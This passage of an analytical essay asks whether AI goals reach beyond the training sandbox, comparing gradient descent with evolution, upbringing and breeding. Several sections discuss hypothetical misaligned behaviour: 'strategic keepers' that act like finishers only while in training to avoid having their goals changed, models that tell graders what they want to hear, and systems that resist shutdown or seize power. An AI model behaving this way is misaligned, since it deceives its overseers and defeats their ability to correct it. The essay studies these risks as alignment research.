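Both tests have weaknesses. A donor who never learns what a gift achieved may still enjoy having given it, a motive the economist James Andreoni calls "warm glow". A sharper test would ask people to choose between a project succeeding while they always believe it failed, and the project failing while they always believe it succeeded. Someone who only wants to feel good about the project should choose the second. Researchers can pose the question but can hardly carry out the choice, so people can give the noble answer without facing its consequences.

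#### Curiosity

Much of the motive for the Moon landings was rivalry, although they look like curiosity on an enormous scale. In a recorded meeting in 1962, President Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and wanted to beat the Soviet Union. Respect among nations is a larger version of respect among neighbours, and the American public could watch the landings on television. The distance the astronauts travelled, about 380,000 kilometres, is therefore weak evidence of how far anyone's curiosity reaches.

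A much cheaper project provides better evidence. In 1879 the botanist William Beal buried twenty bottles of seeds in Michigan to find out how long seeds stay alive in soil. Beal, who was in his forties, planned to have one bottle dug up every five years, so the experiment would last a century. He died in 1924, and his successors have since lengthened the intervals, so the last bottle is due to be dug up in 2100. None of the botanists who dug up the early bottles could expect to see the end of the experiment.

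Beal's experiment fits a goal of increasing knowledge, whoever gains it. He could publish the early results and enjoy the respect of other botanists in his lifetime, but neither required a hundred-year plan. Teaching is a likely explanation for the rest, since science trains its members to value additions to shared knowledge and honours those who start long projects. Small children are intensely curious, but they want to find things out themselves, and would probably not be satisfied to learn that someone else would open a box in a hundred years.

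#### Smallpox

The World Health Organization launched an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. Eradication benefits all future generations, but many of those who funded the campaign or carried it out had more immediate reasons. Countries where the disease was common paid about two-thirds of the roughly $300 million cost to protect their own people. Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox at home, but eradication let them stop vaccinating against its return.

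A result can therefore be worldwide and permanent even if nobody involved had a worldwide or permanent goal. In the campaign to eradicate smallpox, a vaccinator may have wanted only to protect the villages in one district, and a finance minister only to save money. Technology explains much of the campaign, because vaccination and air travel let people protect their own children by removing a virus from other continents. It explains less about the doctors who left countries without smallpox to work in ones that had it. Some of them surely wanted strangers to live, although the campaign also offered adventure and a distinguished career.

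#### Aid to distant people

Anonymous gifts to foreign charities are better evidence that people care about results they cannot observe. The donors never meet the people they help, usually cannot tell which of them the money reached, and gain no reputation. They may still feel good about giving, but many also want the money to do good, which is why charities publish figures on what they achieve.

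Concern for strangers who are present seems to need little teaching. The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that eighteen-month-old children would, without any reward, pick up an object that an unfamiliar adult had dropped and could not reach. This is evidence of concern for people outside the family, but the children could see the stranger's difficulty, so it is not evidence of concern for people out of sight.

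Concern for absent strangers varies much more with upbringing and society. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran an experiment in fifteen societies, including foragers, herders and Americans, in which one person divided a sum of money with an anonymous partner who had no say. Average gifts ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly half. People gave more if their society bought more of its food in markets, or if they belonged to a world religion such as Christianity or Islam. Markets and religions may have taught people to treat strangers fairly, though fairer societies may also have found it easier to trade.

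Argument can also affect how far care reaches. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that concern for others began with relatives and neighbours, and that reasoning then extended it, because a reason to help one person is equally a reason to help anyone in the same position. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues held a contest for the argument that would most increase donations. Participants had a chance to win ten dollars and decided how much of it they would give to charity. Those who read the winning argument, which Singer co-wrote, promised $3.98 on average, compared with $2.58 among those who read an unrelated text.

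The extra $1.40 could come from embarrassment as much as from a lasting change in what the readers cared about, and the experiment lasted only minutes. Stronger evidence of lasting change is that thousands of people, many after reading arguments like Singer's, have pledged to give a tenth of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives, which is a lot to give for the sake of appearances.

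Teaching depends on drives that people already have. Byrnes gives an example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Most people become more likely to take up skateboarding when they see someone they admire do it, because they want to fit in and to be like those they admire. Byrnes thinks that someone without these social drives would learn only a fact about skateboarding. A society in which respected people help distant strangers can therefore pass on the goal of helping them to people who would not have arrived at it alone.

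Of the three explanations, teaching fits concern for distant people best. The variation between societies would be surprising if the drive had simply widened when people met strangers, and near goals alone would not explain anonymous gifts. The explanations can also combine, since an argument like Singer's would have no effect on someone who did not already care about a few people. The human record therefore gives some support to premise 7, that human drives have come to concern more of the world, but much of the widening seems to have needed encouragement from a community. A system trained alone on narrow tasks would have no such community, although a language model has read a great deal of what the community wrote.

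### How much concern stays near

Wide goals are also weak in most people. In the early 1990s, the economist Maureen Cropper and her colleagues asked about 3,000 American households to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save them later. The typical respondent thought saving one person today was worth as much as saving six people in 25 years, or about 45 in 100 years.

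These answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Shane Frederick later asked people about future deaths in several different ways and got very different rates of discounting. When he asked them to compare a death next year directly with a death a century from now, many said the two were equally bad. Some respondents in the earlier survey may also have doubted that a programme would still be working in a hundred years, or assumed that people would find a better solution by then. So that survey is better evidence of how people choose between policies than of how much they think future lives matter.

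The number of distant creatures in danger has little effect on how much people care about them. In a 1992 survey, William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and asked how much they would pay for nets to prevent it. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were 80, 78 and 88 dollars.

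Respondents saw only one of the three numbers, so they may not have known whether it was large. In other surveys, people have offered more for larger benefits, though the increase is usually much less than proportional. A similar pattern appears when people give real money. In an experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who had just earned five dollars could give some of it to fight hunger in Africa. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one girl called Rokia, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people.

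A goal can be insensitive to numbers without being local. The people who offered 80 dollars cared about something outside their own lives, since they would never see the birds. In the notation for goals, their *U* depends on facts far away, but it barely changes when the number of birds is a hundred times larger. Daniel Kahneman suggested that the mental picture of one oil-soaked bird may have determined the payment. A goal like this extends far in space but gives its owner little reason to pursue it to an extreme.

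Spending shows the same preference for what is near. Americans gave about 592 billion dollars to charity in 2024, according to the annual report *Giving USA*, about 6 per cent of it to organisations working on international affairs. Some gifts to churches also pay for work abroad, so the true share is somewhat higher. The governments of the rich countries that coordinate their foreign aid through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development spent 0.33 per cent of their combined national income on it in 2024, less than half of the 0.7 per cent that the United Nations has long asked for.

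Low spending does not prove a lack of concern, since people may think that money sent abroad is wasted or that others should pay. But most people spend freely on their own children without asking such questions. Even a very small concern can matter when acting on it is cheap. Foreign donors paid about 100 million dollars towards eradicating smallpox, roughly ten cents for each person then living in the rich countries.

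## How gradient descent differs from natural selection

Premise 4 of the argument from evolution is that gradient descent resembles natural selection in whatever respects led humans to acquire proxy drives and keep following them after they stopped serving fitness. Both processes raise a score through many small changes, and neither prepares its products for conditions that have not yet come up. But the human case is a good guide to AI only if their differences have little effect on the resulting goals.

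### What each process changes

Natural selection changes genomes. A genome guides the growth of a brain, which then learns from its surroundings for decades. Gradient descent changes a network's weights, the parameters that produce its behaviour, so there is no separate learning stage between the training process and the trained network.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes human evolution as optimization on two levels. Selection takes one step per generation, while each brain learns throughout its life. If a brain updates twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. A developer who copied this arrangement would start many learners from scratch, let each learn for a lifetime, delete them all, and then slightly alter the recipe for the next batch.

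One milder version that researchers tried used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner level than on the outer, but later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation. Developers have found it better to use most of their computing power to train one large model.

The genome also supplies something like a reward. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the neocortex, and a steering part, a largely fixed set of rules that evolution provided. The steering part controls what the learning part learns from, and when. Its signals resemble the reward functions that developers write for AI systems, but are more varied and differ between species.

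### Lifetime learning as the closer comparison

Pope concludes that if genes supply a learning method and a set of rewards, the natural counterpart of an AI's training is a person's upbringing. He argues that once we know someone's learning process, reward circuits and surroundings, we learn nothing more about what that person will value from the fact that evolution produced them. Researchers can also observe human learning today, but nobody can precisely measure the conditions of human evolution.

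Pope once put rough weights on the evidence about how a mind's goals relate to its training. He gave 60 per cent to human learning, 4 per cent to evolution, and the rest to other sources such as economics and machine learning experiments. He later moved much of the weight to the experiments.

Human learning gives a more encouraging picture than evolution. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not get rid of them after becoming very powerful. Pope grants that people do not simply pursue reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a relative. But people's goals have a lot in common with the experiences they found rewarding, so an observer who knew about those experiences could predict many of the goals.

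The dog example is also evidence about scope. A child's reward circuits respond to events in the child's own body, such as the feeling of warm fur. Yet the adult cares about the dog itself, and may leave money for its care after their death. Rewards that depended on nearby events have helped to form a goal about a time when the person will feel nothing. This is better evidence of scope extension than anything in the history of taste, but the extension may depend on specifically human traits, since selection favoured parents whose rewards attached them firmly to other creatures.

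Yudkowsky makes a similar point against the whole comparison. Some animals grow thicker coats in cold weather because they inherited a mechanism that responds to cold. An animal of a species without it would just be cold, and the mechanism requires more inherited machinery than growing the same coat all year. In his view, a loving upbringing likewise works on children because they inherited mechanisms that respond to it, so treating a neural network the same way would have different results.

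The strength of this reply depends on how much the genes specify. Answering CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its rewards. He contrasted this view with a school that gives lifetime learning a smaller role. He put the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tooby and Cosmides in that school, and placed Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to it. The kibbutz children fit either view, because they used an inherited rule to learn from experience whom to treat as siblings.

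Pope also discounts evolution as a comparison because it could not have made humans value inclusive genetic fitness. No ancestral human had that concept, so no one valued it, and selection cannot favour a trait that nobody has. A language model, by contrast, acquires concepts such as human welfare from its training text, and training can give it goals based on them.

One commenter replies that our ancestors did know what grandchildren were. Wanting as many grandchildren as possible would have been a far better guide to fitness than the drives people have, yet people usually care more about comfort, curiosity and status. The lack of a concept of fitness therefore explains why nobody wants fitness in the biologist's sense, but not why the wish for descendants is so often weak. A model that has a concept of human welfare may similarly give it little weight. Another commenter notes that people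 value doing what is right although philosophers still disagree about what that is, so the text does not determine which version of such a concept a model would adopt.

### Ev's surprises

The worry about unforeseen goals remains even if lifetime learning is the better comparison. Byrnes illustrates this with a story about a demigod, Ev, who designs humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives to direct it, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food that increases with hunger. She tests them on the savannah, adjusts the design, and then leaves them alone until the present day.

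Suppose a designer called Ev had given humans drives that were sensible for life on the savannah, and knew every detail of the design. She would still have trouble recognising the results today. Some people refuse to walk under ladders or care a great deal about astrology. Others dislike the hunger or attention span she gave them and take drugs to change it. The drive to explore their surroundings now leads people to sit indoors and explore the landscapes of video games.

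In Byrnes's comparison, Ev stands for the programmers, a human lifetime for a training run, and adult humans for the finished systems. He expects some AI systems to eventually act on their own and invent new technology without detailed human approval, just as people did after Ev stopped watching. The story gives less reason for concern about systems whose developers keep watching and can revise the design, as Ev could have done in response to ice cream if she had returned every ten years.

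The story gives little evidence about scope, meaning how much of the world a goal concerns. Someone playing a video game is concerned with less of the world than someone foraging in a valley. People who follow Jupiter for astrology mostly want to know about their own love lives and careers, so the planet's distance doesn't show how far their concern extends. Only a few of Byrnes's examples, such as organised religion, involve goals that often concern distant people or future generations.

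### An opposite match

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution rather than to human learning. He compares human learning to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from the text it is given while its weights stay the same. Gradient descent needs far more text than any person reads in a lifetime, and training a network on one skill can make it lose another. A person can learn from a handful of examples, as a model can in context, and seldom loses a skill suddenly. Human intelligence also develops in a slow phase that shapes the species and a quick phase that shapes the individual, which correspond to a model's training and its use.

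Buckman concedes that large models have more parameters than human DNA could hold, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. He suggests that training may store more in weights than biology stores in genes.

If in-context learning corresponds to a human life, as he suggests, the human record becomes more relevant to the scope of an AI system's goals. Much of the widening of human concern came from other people's teaching, after natural selection had shaped human drives. The counterpart of that teaching would be whatever a model reads while working, so a goal could widen after training had ended. The effect would probably be briefer than in a person, because a change that exists only in the context disappears with it unless the system keeps a record for later use.

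### How much each can hold

DNA is a chain of bases of four kinds, so each base carries two bits of information. The human genome has about 3 billion of them:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes, or 750 megabytes

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes, or 810 gigabytes

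The weights therefore have room for 1,080 times as much information as the genome. The ratio may be higher, because much of the genome is repetitive and seems to do nothing. If only a tenth of it mattered, the ratio would be 10,800. It may also be lower, since weights often work nearly as well at half a byte each, which would reduce the ratio to 270. A commenter on Buckman's essay thinks models are so large mainly because dense layers, which connect every unit to every unit in the next layer, are easy to train and run quickly on current hardware. The part of the model responsible for its abilities might be much smaller. Even at a hundredth of the size, it would take up about eleven times as much space as the genome.

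The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 of them. Genes can supply general rules for growing circuits, but experience has to set most of the details. Llama stores 16 bits for each of its connections, and gradient descent can adjust every connection separately.

Natural selection also adds information to the genome slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, that it added only a handful of bits per generation. As a rough calculation, if a couple has eight children and two live to reproduce, selection keeps one in four, which adds at most two bits. Over 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations, that is at most 24,000 bits, about a page of text. Sexual reproduction complicates this calculation and may raise the limit, but gradient descent is still much faster.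 Yudkowsky and Soares hold that it adds more information to a model in a thousand batches of text than selection adds to genes in a thousand generations.

### Why a small genome may have favoured real friendship

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the deep differences between gradient descent and natural selection make humane values less likely in AI, though critics often cite those differences as grounds for optimism. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. The genome had no room for instructions on faking friendship in every situation, and a simple way to make people look like good friends was to make them good friends. Honesty may have developed similarly. People had to seem honest before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe, so selection sometimes produced people who cared about honesty itself.

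A network trained by gradient descent has room to store a huge number of patterns about what to say in which conversation, without any general attachment to honesty. A language model learns to predict what people write about betraying a friend, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to predicting a conversation between aliens. A network can learn what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as a person can learn what drunk people are likely to say without getting drunk.

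They don't think copying the ancestral environment would help. Natural selection itself would probably not produce human values again if it started over from jellyfish, and most evolved animals lack them. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs. Biologists are still studying how friendship evolved, so anyone who tried to recreate the conditions would probably leave out something important.

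How far this argument goes depends partly on how strongly gradient descent favours simple solutions. A critic of MIRI's position notes that many settings of the weights compute the same function, and that simple functions tend to correspond to far more settings than complicated ones do. Training is therefore more likely to arrive at a simple function. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias toward simplicity, but think it is much weaker than the genome's. A developer can strengthen this bias by testing honesty in many unusual situations, since a dishonest policy has to become more complicated to get around each test. The simplest policy that passes may still be something other than honesty, such as telling the graders what they want to hear.

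A network's capacity also affects the scope of the goals it learns. Suppose that a network can learn either "make the tests pass" or "make the tests pass before this session ends". The second goal takes slightly more room to represent, which matters less in a network with 405 billion parameters than in a small genome. The pressure to leave out such limits may therefore be weaker in AI training than it was in human evolution. However, Ngo and colleagues have suggested that networks favour goals without time limits because they are simpler to represent. These arguments point in opposite directions, and neither includes a measurement of the effect's size.

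Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 126 layers that each perform about four operations in sequence, so it produces each piece of text in about 500 sequential steps. Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" was that the models of that year were enormous collections of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structure. A mind of that kind might hardly have goals, let alone broad ones. The guess fits later systems less well, because models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering can take many more steps.

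### Random and directed changes

Mutations occur without regard to what would help. Gradient descent calculates the direction that would help most and moves that way. If *w* stands for all the weights, *L*(*w*) for the error on the training data and *η* for the size of a step, each update is:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

The term ∇*L*(*w*) lists how much the error would rise for a tiny increase in each weight. In a space with *n* dimensions, a random step typically moves about 1/√*n* of its length along the best direction. For 405 billion weights, √*n* is about 636,000, so a random step typically changes the error by about 1/636,000 as much as a step of the same size in the best direction, and half the time it increases the error. Natural selection compensates by acting on many variants at once and eliminating the worse ones.

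Buckman notes that, under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness. He regards gradient descent as a much more efficient way of calculating the same update. The two processes differ in their random variation, however. Where neither process favors a particular direction, random mutations shift each parameter independently, while the random errors of gradient descent shift related parameters together because they come from the samples of data it uses. Selection can also try out new ways of building an organism, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts parameters within a design that the developers have fixed.

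Gradient descent makes directed changes, while natural selection relies on random mutation, so gradient descent should remove unwanted behaviour more thoroughly, provided that the behaviour affects the score. It does not remove the unwanted part of a goal if that part concerns things the rewards don't measure.

### Breeders and their animals

Developers choose what a model reads, which tasks it practises and what earns a reward, whereas nobody chose the conditions in which humans evolved. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, therefore thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. If people had been bred to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans managed the breeding carefully, he thinks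 it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* illustrates the comparison with dogs, which have acquired a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. Judging dogs by how well they spread their genes in any environment would miss the point of the breeding, and the post argues that judging humans by their use of contraception makes the same mistake.

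The post argues that gradient descent has further advantages over breeding. It does not depend on lucky mutations, and it can give a network a concept of what people want from a companion, which no breeder could put into a dog's genome. Developers can also choose the reward, whereas the human brain often rewards cruelty and cheating. But this control helps only if developers reward the right things. The post mentions models that go along with users' delusions because their training also rewarded them for being enjoyable to talk to. Such a model does what it was rewarded for, but not what its developers wanted.

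The author is less confident about extremely capable dogs. Superintelligent dogs might build a world full of happy dogs and ideal owners, and push actual humans aside. This goal would be wider than any that dogs have now, but it is only a thought experiment.

A member of MIRI's staff uses tigers to answer the comparison between training and breeding. A tiger's prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so selection for camouflage allowed a bright orange coat that is very conspicuous to humans. Training likewise controls only what developers test. Breeders also start from an animal whose nature they know, yet they have produced pugs that struggle to breathe. The staff member thinks AI systems can vary in many more ways than dogs. A critic replies that developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which no breeder can do, and that the real difficulty is knowing which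 examples to choose.

Another objection to the comparison with dog breeding is that dogs, once bred, still live with people who feed and confine them. Humans went from having few options to being able to remake their surroundings, and an AI that gained power over people would go through a similar change. Developers cannot test how a model would behave as ruler of the world without making it the ruler or persuading it that it is.

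In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer a related argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who holds that competition among AI systems will amount to natural selection and so will favour selfish ones. They agree that AI systems could meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, as domestic animals do. But they argue that human choices direct the process, and that engineers copy improvements from one line of systems to another and redesign whole systems at once. Fierce competition among breeders can produce very docile animals, because buyers want docility.

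They see a grave danger if AI systems "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. The systems that avoided being switched off would then leave the most copies, so selection would favour self-preservation directly. Their argument does not consider that a system might preserve itself to achieve some other goal, so it does not answer the concern that a goal with broad scope can give a system a reason to resist shutdown.

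### How soon errors are corrected

Natural selection acts against a mistake only when the mistake reduces the number of descendants. One commenter suggests that fitness is roughly a count of grandchildren, which is known only after about fifty years. Changing the population then takes many more generations. In the invented example of the foragers and the jelly, the misfiring taste for sweetness took about 850 years to become a minority trait. Developers, by contrast, can examine a model during training, change the data or the reward, and continue.

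Pope uses the slowness of selection to explain why human abilities rose so suddenly. For most animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, the results of individual learning, which takes 1.2 billion steps per generation, began to accumulate. He estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as selection, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives. He sees no similar loss of learning in AI development, so he doesn't expect this mechanism to cause a sharp left turn there.

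Pope argues that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards did not refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process supervising it, and then leave it alone. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers should worry about their fuel tanks exploding, but the landmines are no evidence about that risk. Pope does think abilities could rise quickly in other ways, through AI systems that contribute to AI research or look for their own training data. He expects that people can study both in existing systems.

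The philosopher William MacAskill uses the same kinds of difference to criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts the evolution analogy as a way to show beginners that training does not automatically produce what you trained for, but thinks it is a poor guide to how hard alignment is. His main objection is that developers try to make models behave well in new situations, whereas evolution had no goal of producing creatures that would maximize fitness in new environments. He argues that developers can test a model in a wide range of settings, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and can partly look inside the network. They can also shape individual minds in much finer detail than evolution could, and train away a general desire for power, which evolution often favoured.

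Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replies that MacAskill mistakes what the comparison is meant to show. On Gillen's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution, along with examples from AI, to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated even within a single training run. In his view, they argue separately that some complications are hard to spot and fix, and that others appear only after a system has reflected on its goals, corrected itself or built new systems. MacAskill's points about testing and inspection concern whether developers can spot problems, and his other points concern whether they can fix them. Gillen thinks the odd behaviour of present models shows that current methods do neither well enough, and that MacAskill ignores the complications that appear late.

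A critic of Gillen's reply doubts that the book makes this distinction between a single training run and the whole development process. Gillen explains that by a single run he means gradient descent on a dataset, with no person checking the results and making adjustments. The critic thinks few readers would take the book that way, and that if it did mean a single run, it should have explained how its argument applies to training as developers actually practise it.

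Gillen's version is easier to defend, but under it evolution supports only the claim that an unsupervised process produces unexpected goals, which MacAskill already accepts. The disagreement about how likely disaster is then depends on the other claims, for which humans provide much less evidence. Ev's story cannot show whether regular inspection would have been enough, because she never inspected anything.

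Rob Bensinger of MIRI makes an argument about inspection that does not depend on evolution. Tests of a general who is too weak to seize power are a poor guide to what he will do with a large army, even if the ruler gives him only one new soldier a day and feels safe because the army grows so slowly. Quick correction may fail for the same reason when it matters most. The analogy assumes that the general's ambition extends beyond his present post, and whether training produces such ambition is the question of scope.

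### Effects on divergence and on scope

Each entry in the table below compares AI training with human evolution, with reward in the place of fitness.

| Difference in AI training | Effect on divergence | Effect on scope extension |
|---|---|---|
| Training changes the weights directly, with no genome in between | Less likely, because training can alter the learned goal itself | Says nothing about scope |
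| The weights hold about a thousand times more than the genome | Disputed: they can store the intended goal, but also many patterns that only imitate it | Perhaps less likely, because storing a limit on a goal costs little |
| Changes are directed | Less likely where a flaw affects the score, no effect elsewhere | Says nothing about scope |
| Developers choose the environment and the reward | Less likely if training covers the conditions of later use | Depends on the choice: long or wide-ranging tasks can train a broad goal directly, which is not extension |
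| People can correct errors within days or weeks | Less likely for errors that people can detect | Less likely only if the wider goal shows in behaviour while people can still correct it |
| The model learns from human writing | Less likely if training attaches its goals to the concepts in the text | More likely, because the text describes many goals about distant people and times |

Most of the differences between gradient descent and natural selection make divergence less likely, so the human examples of sweeteners and contraception probably overstate how far a carefully trained model would depart from its training in familiar conditions. The differences have much less effect on whether a model's goals extend beyond the training environment. Even precise, quick and well-directed changes to the weights can leave that open if the model would behave the same way in training in either case.

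Human writing is the main exception. Language models are trained on the arguments that helped widen people's concern for distant strangers. A model that can predict how a generous person would write about famine has at least a representation of a goal that covers the whole world, though it need not share that goal. Whether the model comes to act on it will depend on which of the many characters in its training text later training reinforces.

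## What rewards inside a sandbox can teach about the world outside it

Natural selection depended on events over large areas and many years. If a Stone Age woman quarrelled with a neighbouring band, and its members killed her grandson thirty years later, she left fewer descendants, and the genes behind her temper became a little rarer. Droughts, diseases and the fate of her nieces' children also affected her inclusive genetic fitness. The reward in a sandbox depends on much less. When automatic tests grade a model's program there, nothing that happens in the next building or the following week can change the grade.

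Human drives may be a poor guide to the scope of AI goals. Some wide human concerns may have increased fitness. For example, a hunter who cared how he would be remembered may have left a reputation that helped his children marry well. A model, however, has never received a reward for anything beyond its sandbox, so we might expect its goals to stay inside.

But human goals don't extend as far into the future as the signal that shaped them. In a population of constant size, a person has on average two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, and each generation carries half as much of the person's genes per descendant as the one before. The expected number of copies stays the same, so descendants living centuries later together count as much toward fitness as children do. Yet most people care far more about their next meal and their living relatives. This is probably because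 our ancestors could do little for their distant descendants except keep their own children alive, so a drive to feed a hungry child was enough.

Training can reward or penalize only effects within the range of its signal, but the resulting mind can also have goals beyond that range. Carlsmith points out that evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected people for the effects of their actions in a trillion years. Some people still try to influence the future that far ahead.

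### What no update can depend on

A training update can respond only to events that have already happened, so Carlsmith concludes that training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the incentivized episode. For example, no training process on Earth could penalize a model for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion.

Training penalizes concern for later events when that concern lowers the reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. The model calculates that the problem is more likely to be solved eventually if it spends the time writing a letter asking the world to solve it within the next century. The model gets no reward for the letter, and the training update makes such letters less likely.

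The argument applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes. Carlsmith still suspects that longer episodes make wider goals somewhat more likely. A model that trains on month-long projects gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences and predicts them better, so it has more of the habits it would need to pursue a long-term goal. He also has a vague feeling that such a model is more likely to come to care about the indefinite future, but he says he can't justify it.

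Developers may also teach long-term goals on purpose. A company that wants a model to raise its profits over several years can't wait years to give each reward, but it can reward actions that its staff expect to be profitable later. The reward still depends only on present events, but the model may come to care about the later profits, or it may learn only to impress the staff. Carlsmith adds that people who judge actions by their predicted results will find it hard to distinguish similar long-term goals. A plan that makes the company rich by harming outsiders may look the same in the first week as one that makes it rich without harming them.

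### Goals without a time limit

Carlsmith himself gives the main reply to his argument, which is that goals have no time limit unless something adds one. If developers train a model on maths problems, "solve the problem I've been given" is a natural goal for it to learn. The five-minute limit restricts how long the model can work, but the model may still care about the problem afterwards, just as a student who runs out of time in an exam may still want to know the answer.

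A model may also measure time in clicks or simulation steps rather than minutes or days, since its training might limit it to a set number of them. Developers can pause a simulation, speed it up or leave a conversation open for a week, so a goal that ends after 100 clicks could last a minute or a year. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes a goal more likely to extend beyond the episode.

However, a goal can be local without mentioning a limit. A model may want its answer to be honest and not care what happens afterward. This goal is about a property of the act, so it doesn't need a deadline to be local.

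Goals can even be narrower than an episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a system in which each action aims only at the rewards that determine its own reinforcement. In standard reinforcement learning, training strengthens the action at step *t* according to its return:

*G*<sub>t</sub> = *r*<sub>t</sub> + *γr*<sub>t+1</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>t+2</sub> + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and *γ*, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. Rewards from earlier steps do not count, so a system that pursues this return might abandon work it had already begun. When the only reward comes at the end and *γ* is 1, every action has the same return, so the system behaves like one that pursues reward over the whole episode.

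Whether goals lack limits by default therefore depends on what kind of thing a network learns first. Carlsmith thinks it may first learn a mix of habits and impulses and settle on an explicit goal only later, perhaps when it reflects on what it really wants. Some people have adopted very long-term goals by reflecting on ethics. But he doubts that this is much evidence about AI, since many people never reflect systematically, and many who do still choose to focus on the near future.

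### Two goals that earn the same reward

Suppose a model's task is to write a program that passes a set of tests. Its goal might be to finish the task now, which would make it a finisher, or to keep the task finished, which would make it a keeper. A keeper's goal is nonlocal because it requires the program to go on working after the session ends.

In an ordinary sandbox episode, finishers and keepers do the same thing. Both write the program and pass the tests. Suppose that before this training a finisher is four times as likely as a keeper. If we treat training as evidence about which goal the system has, Bayes' rule gives:

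odds after training = odds before training × (probability of the behaviour from a finisher ÷ probability of the behaviour from a keeper)

The probabilities are equal, so each episode multiplies the odds by 1. After a million episodes the odds are still four to one, and there is still a 20 per cent chance that the system is a keeper.

Now the developers add episodes in which the system earns less reward if it works to keep the task finished. Once the tests pass, it can move on to another graded task or use its remaining time to lock the program against later changes. Suppose that a finisher moves on 90 per cent of the time and a keeper 60 per cent. Each time the system moves on, the odds that it is a finisher rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. After it has moved on ten times, the odds are about 231 to one, and after twenty, about 13,300 to one.

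Twenty well-chosen episodes achieve what a million ordinary ones could not. This supports Carlsmith's view that developers can train away many long-term goals by offering the model a chance to give up reward now for something later, and penalizing it when it does.

He adds that this works reliably only before the model understands that it is in training. A keeper that understands this may move on every time, because locking the program would lead the developers to change its goal. To account for this, suppose that 1 of the keepers' 20 percentage points is strategic keepers, which behave exactly like finishers during training. The other 19 are naive keepers, which move on 60 per cent of the time. The table gives each type's weight relative to the finishers' 80.

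| Added episodes | Finishers | Naive keepers | Strategic keepers | Chance that the system is a keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 19 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 80 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.006 | 1 | 1.2% |

Adding more episodes of this kind would never bring the chance below 1 in 81, because strategic keepers always pass. A developer would have to use other evidence, such as an inspection of the network, or start the added episodes before the model knows enough to be strategic.

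Bayes' rule is an idealization of gradient descent. A reasoner who follows it adjusts the weights of many hypotheses, whereas gradient descent changes a single network a little at a time. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this comparison and describes its limits. Training can reinforce or penalize only behaviour that occurs. Many models finish training without trying certain ways of cheating that would have earned high reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. In the example, a keeper that never thought of locking the program would pass every added episode.

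The order of learning matters too. *Physics of RL*, a study of simplified training, argues that one motivation may win because it improves the reward faster than another, even if both would eventually do equally well. A goal that never affects behaviour may also fade. A strategic keeper must keep checking whether it is still in training, which takes effort that a finisher can spend on the task. So ordinary episodes might slightly favour finishers after all.

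Gradient descent could also create a wide goal because that goal leads to more reward. A model whose goal does not fit the reward well would get more reward if it understood its training and wanted something in the distant future, since it would then try to score well to avoid being changed. Carlsmith doubts that small updates can easily produce such a goal. He compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to the connections in his brain would make him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith does not rule it out, because intuitions about what many small steps can achieve are unreliable, as when people doubted that eyes could evolve.

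### How much a simple goal weighs

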